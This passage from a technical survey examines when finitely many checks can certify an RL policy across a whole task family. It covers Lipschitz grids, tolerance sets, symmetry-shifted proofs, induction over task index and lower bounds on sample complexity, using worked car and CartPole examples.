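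*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) measures the shift by how far each task has moved. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a policy's expected loss has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the environment, a shift of distance W can raise the average loss by at most L·W. In the slip example, the success probability changes by at most five times the change in p, so moving p from 2% to 2.2% lowers the average success probability by at most one percentage point. This bound limits the average but not the share of tasks below a sharp threshold, which can still go from zero to 100%. The bound also requires an upper limit on the shift and a Lipschitz constant, neither of which Theorem 5.1 needs.

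Schnitzer and colleagues don't claim any protection against such changes. They note that the distributions may differ in the move from a simulator to a real robot, and they leave including a measured amount of shift in the guarantee to future work.

An ordered sequence of tasks, such as the inductive families of Subramanian and colleagues, violates the second condition because its first members are not random draws. Suppose p is zero in task 0 and rises by 0.0001 with each further task. The success probability stays above 0.90 on tasks 0 to 199, so with 1,000 runs each, all 200 tasks would almost certainly pass at B = 0.8. The success probability is below 0.8 on every task from number 437 onwards, yet applying the theorem to the 200 passes would give a probability of at least 92.8% that "a new task" meets the requirement.

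## When finitely many tasks can cover a whole family

A policy that passes the first 200 tasks in a sequence may still fail task 437 if its performance can drift without limit. Finitely many checks can cover a whole family only if the unchecked tasks are related to the checked ones in some known way. Smoothness provides that relation when performance changes slowly from task to task, and symmetry provides it when each task is a shifted copy of the one before.

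### Ten checks for a continuous range

The grid argument for states also applies to tasks. Suppose a number θ between 0 and 10 describes the task, such as how heavily a car is loaded. Suppose also that a fixed policy's success probability changes by at most 0.2 per unit change in θ, and that the policy must succeed with probability at least 0.85. If it succeeds with probability 0.95 at some θ, it has a margin of 0.1, so it meets the requirement everywhere within 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 of that θ. If its success probability is at least 0.95 at each of 0.5, 1.5, …, 9.5, it therefore meets the requirement on every task from 0 to 10.

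The ten checks can be statistical. If all 104 runs on a task succeed, the lower bound on the policy's success probability there is 0.95, with an error probability below 0.5%. With 95% confidence, all ten bounds are correct and the policy meets the requirement on every task in the range. Unlike the bounds for randomly drawn tasks, this result assumes no distribution over tasks and allows no exceptions, but it does require the rate of 0.2.

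If the policy must succeed with probability one, there is no spare margin, so the radius is zero and no finite number of checks is enough. A certificate can supply a different kind of margin. Suppose V falls in expectation by at least 0.1 at every state outside the goal, and this drop changes by at most 0.2 per unit of θ. Then V still falls in expectation on every task less than 0.5 away, so the policy succeeds with probability one on those tasks too. This requires that the goal stays the same and that the car still can't leave the set where the conditions hold. At a distance of exactly 0.5 the drop may be zero, so covering the family takes eleven evenly spaced tasks, which leave a drop of at least 0.009 on every task in it.

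### Tolerance sets

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, study a library of policies. Each policy is trained on one source task and then used unchanged on other tasks. Let J(θ, π) be the performance of policy π on task θ. Training is partly random, so let Π(θ) contain all the policies that it may produce for θ. The signed divergence from θ to another task θ′ is the worst loss among them:

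D(θ; θ′) = sup [J(θ, π) − J(θ′, π)], over all π in Π(θ).

The divergence depends on the direction. In one of their examples, one policy earns 10 on task 1 and 5 on task 2, while another earns 0 and 8. A policy loses at most 5 going from task 1 to task 2, but can lose 8 going the other way. With a tolerance of 6, task 1 covers task 2, but task 2 doesn't cover task 1. An ordinary distance between tasks can't express this, because it is the same in both directions.

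The tolerance set of θ contains every task θ′ whose divergence from θ is at most a chosen tolerance κ. Cho and colleagues define task-space complexity as the smallest number of source tasks whose tolerance sets cover the whole range. This number can be low even when the policy is bad. A policy that fails equally badly on every task performs no worse when transferred to another, so a single source task covers the range. The policy therefore needs a surplus of at least κ on its source task, like the 0.1 above.

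**Inner and outer balls.** Let L be the largest divergence per unit of distance from θ to any task within some radius r. If L is positive, every task within

min{r, κ/L}

of θ belongs to the tolerance set. This is the inner ball, and in the car example its radius is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. For an outer ball, suppose the divergence grows by at least m > 0 per unit of distance and no task beyond r meets the tolerance. The tolerance set then lies within κ/m of θ, which gives a minimum number of source tasks. If the worst loss is exactly 0.2 per unit in both directions, fewer than ten can't cover the range.

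A single policy usually can't produce such an outer ball, because if its performance varies smoothly and falls as θ increases, it rises as θ decreases. The set Π(θ) must therefore contain at least d + 1 policies with different weaknesses, where d is the number of task parameters.

As with grids over states, the number of source tasks can grow exponentially with d. With a radius of 0.5 and parameters that each run from 0 to 10, a square grid requires 225 tasks for two parameters and about 6.4 million for five.

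### Choosing the source tasks

Finding the smallest cover is hard even on a finite grid of tasks. Cho and colleagues use a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the task that covers the most grid points not yet covered. On a grid of N tasks, it picks at most ln N + 1 times as many tasks as the smallest cover contains, or about ten times as many for N = 10,000.

Balls that cover the grid can still miss tasks between grid points. If every task lies within δ of a grid point, shrinking each inner ball's radius by δ and covering the grid with the smaller balls ensures that the original balls cover every task. Each task is within δ of a grid point, and that grid point is within the reduced radius of a source, so the task lies in that source's original inner ball.

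The experiments use two systems, each with two task parameters. The first is a mass on a spring with a damper, where stiffness and damping vary over a 100 × 100 grid of tasks. The second is CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole, with pole length and cart mass varying over a 20 × 20 grid. Each source task has 30 controllers with slightly different settings in the first system and five separately trained policies in the second. The table shows how many source tasks the greedy method chose.

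| Basis for the tolerance sets | Mass-spring-damper | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at every grid task | 4 | 31 |
| Largest valid balls on the grid, up to radius r | 40 | 95 |
| Balls from the highest rate on the grid | 113 | 178 |
| Balls from an estimated rate | 139 | 229 |

Random choice with the same estimated balls needed about 296 and 290 source tasks, so the greedy method needed 53% and 21% fewer. But balls cover the tasks inefficiently. In the CartPole example that Cho and colleagues plot, the tolerance set stretches far along the cart-mass axis, and a ball can't match that shape. An estimated rate does take fewer evaluations on a large grid, about 46,500 per source task in the first system, compared with 300,000 for evaluating every controller on every grid task.

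### Estimated rates, jumps and unbounded families

Cho and colleagues describe the coverage in the last row of the table as empirical. It isn't proved, because finitely many evaluations can't bound the rate of an arbitrary function. Their estimate is the highest rate found among sampled tasks, raised by 10%, and the true rate may be higher still. When they tested further tasks inside the selected balls, all 2,780 met the tolerance in the first system, as did 4,557 of 4,580 in CartPole, where the worst loss was 1.37 times the tolerance.

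In the car example, suppose the true rate is 0.25 instead of 0.2. Each check then covers only 0.4 to either side. The ten checks leave a fifth of the range uncovered, and the success probability at θ = 1 could be as low as 0.825.

A known model can provide a valid rate, but it may be far too high. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 100. If the next-state probabilities change by a total of at most 0.01 per unit of θ, Cho and colleagues' general bound allows performance to change by up to 99 per unit of θ. The bound has to allow for changes at every state, including states the policy never visits.

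Sudden failures are a worse problem than an inaccurate rate. If vibration makes the car crash at every load between 6.9 and 7.1, all ten checks can still pass, because the nearest ones are at 6.5 and 7.5. Engineers who know where performance jumps can cover the loads on each side of the jump separately. A jump at 7.3 requires eight checks below it and three above.

Finitely many intervals of width 1 cannot cover a range without an upper limit, so Cho and colleagues assume a closed and bounded set of tasks. Such a set can still contain an infinite sequence of tasks. If task i has θ = 10 − 10/2ⁱ, every task lies between 0 and 10, and ten checks cover them all. In the car family, however, the start and goal keep moving left without limit.

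### Shifting one proof to every task

For such a family, symmetry can do what smoothness can't. Suppose a car starts task 0 at position 12 and has its goal at 0, and each further task moves both one unit left. Let T be this shift. If there is no obstacle and the dynamics are the same everywhere, an action that takes the car from s to s′ also takes it from Ts to Ts′. Given a policy π₀ and a certificate V₀ for task 0, define

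πᵢ(s) = π₀(T⁻ⁱs) and Vᵢ(s) = V₀(T⁻ⁱs).

In task i the car now moves as it would in task 0, but i units further right, and V falls by the same amount at each step. With random noise, the argument still works if the distribution of next states shifts in the same way. A single proof covering every start in task 0 therefore gives an all-states guarantee for every task in the infinite family.

If V₀ is the distance to the goal, V resets to 12 at the start of every task. This violates Subramanian and colleagues' requirement that V decrease from one task to the next, so that requirement isn't necessary for success on every task. The reset also means that later tasks don't draw their steps from a shared budget.

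The policy itself has to be a shifted copy. A neural network that receives the car's absolute position may behave differently at −40 than at 10, even if the two situations are equivalent. Giving it the position relative to the goal removes this risk. Cho and colleagues similarly note that moving a box from left to right mirrors moving it from right to left, but the divergence between the two tasks can be large if the policies don't exploit the symmetry.

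*Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues, 2019) applies the same principle to aircraft that fly between waypoints. It computes a set containing every state the aircraft can reach within a time limit, then shifts and rotates that set for other pairs of waypoints. This reuse saved up to 66% of the computation time. A proof that the aircraft avoids a building carries over to a new route only if the building has the same position relative to that route, or if the new set of unsafe states lies within the old one after the same shift and rotation.

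**A fixed obstacle.** This requirement fails when the start and goal move but the obstacle stays, as in the car family of Subramanian and colleagues. The straight route in task i runs from 12 − i to −i, so a small obstacle at −3.5 blocks it in tasks 4 to 15. In tasks 0 to 3 the obstacle lies beyond the goal, and from task 16 onwards it lies behind the start. The shifted proof therefore covers all but twelve tasks. If each of those twelve gets its own policy and proof, thirteen proofs cover the infinite family.

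It may be possible to handle the twelve tasks together. Relative to the goal, their obstacles are at 0.5, 1.5, …, 11.5. A policy that leaves the line at the start and rejoins it only at the goal would avoid them all, so one proof would cover all twelve tasks. *SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) automates this kind of check for routes with many segments. It groups segments that are copies of each other, moves all the nearby obstacles into one common frame, and checks a single set of reachable states against them. If the set touches an obstacle, it splits the group and repeats the check. It was up to 20 times faster than the tools it used for the underlying calculations.

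Imposing a symmetry during training despite the obstacle can cause errors far from it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) show in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* that a local error in the one-step value update can spread through the whole value function. They bound the resulting error by the largest one-step error divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times the largest one-step error for γ = 0.99. They therefore train a second, unconstrained policy and switch to it where the symmetry appears to fail.

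### Induction over the task index

Shifting is a special case of mathematical induction, which requires two proofs:

1. **Base case:** π₀ and V₀ meet the certificate conditions on task 0.
2. **Induction step:** for every i, if πᵢ and Vᵢ meet the conditions on task i, the updated πᵢ₊₁ and Vᵢ₊₁ meet them on task i + 1.

Successful runs on the first five tasks can support the base case, but they don't prove the inductive step for every i. In the earlier sequence with a slowly rising slip probability, the step "if the success probability is at least 0.8 on one task, it is at least 0.8 on the next" holds up to task 436 and then fails.

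Induction can also work when the policy changes, as in the earlier example, where a rule multiplies the steering parameter by 0.9 and adds 0.05, starting from 0.80. If the parameter is between 0.5 and 0.8, the next one is between 0.5 and 0.77, so it always stays in the original interval. In the obstacle-free car family, it is therefore enough to prove that every parameter from 0.5 to 0.8 works on task 0. This interval is bounded, so finitely many checks can cover it if a valid rate is available.

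A policy can remain optimal as a problem grows even though its success probability falls towards zero. In *1–2–3–Go!*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compute optimal policies for small versions of a problem and learn from them a decision tree that applies to any size. In one example, the agent must pass through k blocks, and leaving any block except the last ends in failure half the time. The same rule is optimal for every k, but its success probability is 0.5^(k−1), which is 1 for k = 1 and about one in a thousand for k = 11. Azeem and colleagues report that their policies were mostly close to optimal where they could check, and acknowledge that they can't guarantee this for versions too large to analyse.

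### The cost of finding a general policy

All these arguments start from a given policy. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) ask how many queries it takes to find a policy that does well on average across a distribution of environments. A query reveals the reward and next state for a chosen state and action. The environments share the same states and actions, and each run lasts H steps and earns a total reward of at most 1.

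If rewards differ by at most a between environments, and next-state distributions by at most b in total variation, then any policy's value differs by at most (a + b)·H, where H is the horizon. With H = 100 and a = b = 0.0001, the bound is 0.02, so a policy that is good in one environment is good in all of them. When the differences are around 1/H, the bound is too large to be useful.

Malik and colleagues prove that learning can then take exponentially many queries, even under a condition they call Weak Proximity. This condition requires the environments to have similar rewards and transitions, and one policy to be near-optimal in all of them from the common starting state. In their example, each of a robot's tasks has several valid goals, but only one goal is valid in every task.

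Their proof uses a tree where the agent goes left or right at each step, with such a goal hidden inside. For H = 100, the tree has about 563 trillion branches halfway down, and each contains a path with total reward 1. This path changes from one environment to the next in every branch except one, where it stays the same. A single environment is easy to solve, because an algorithm can pick any branch and follow the rewards. To do well in all of them, it has to find the branch with the fixed path, and it must search about half of the branches to have an even chance of succeeding.

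The paper states the lower bound as the smaller of |A|^H and 2^d, up to a constant factor, where |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features describing a state and action. However, the construction supports only about |A|^(H/2), which is still exponential in H. Once an algorithm has solved one ordinary branch, a single query in each other branch is usually enough to recognise the special one.

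Strong Proximity removes the obstacle by requiring one policy to be near-optimal in every environment from every state, including states that this policy would never reach, rather than by making the dynamics more similar. This rules out the tree, where the right action in an ordinary branch depends on the environment. An algorithm can now choose its actions one step at a time by sampling environments, estimating the value of each action at the current state, and taking the action with the best average. The environments' rewards may differ by any amount.

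For H = 100, two actions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 9 million sampled environments per step, or 900 million in all. Doubling H multiplies this total by about nine but roughly squares the number of branches in the tree. The result assumes that all environments share the same deterministic transitions and that the algorithm can estimate the best achievable value from any state. Malik and colleagues call this setting very restrictive. The guarantee also applies to average performance, so if the best possible average is 1, a policy within 0.1 of it may still fail completely in one environment out of ten.
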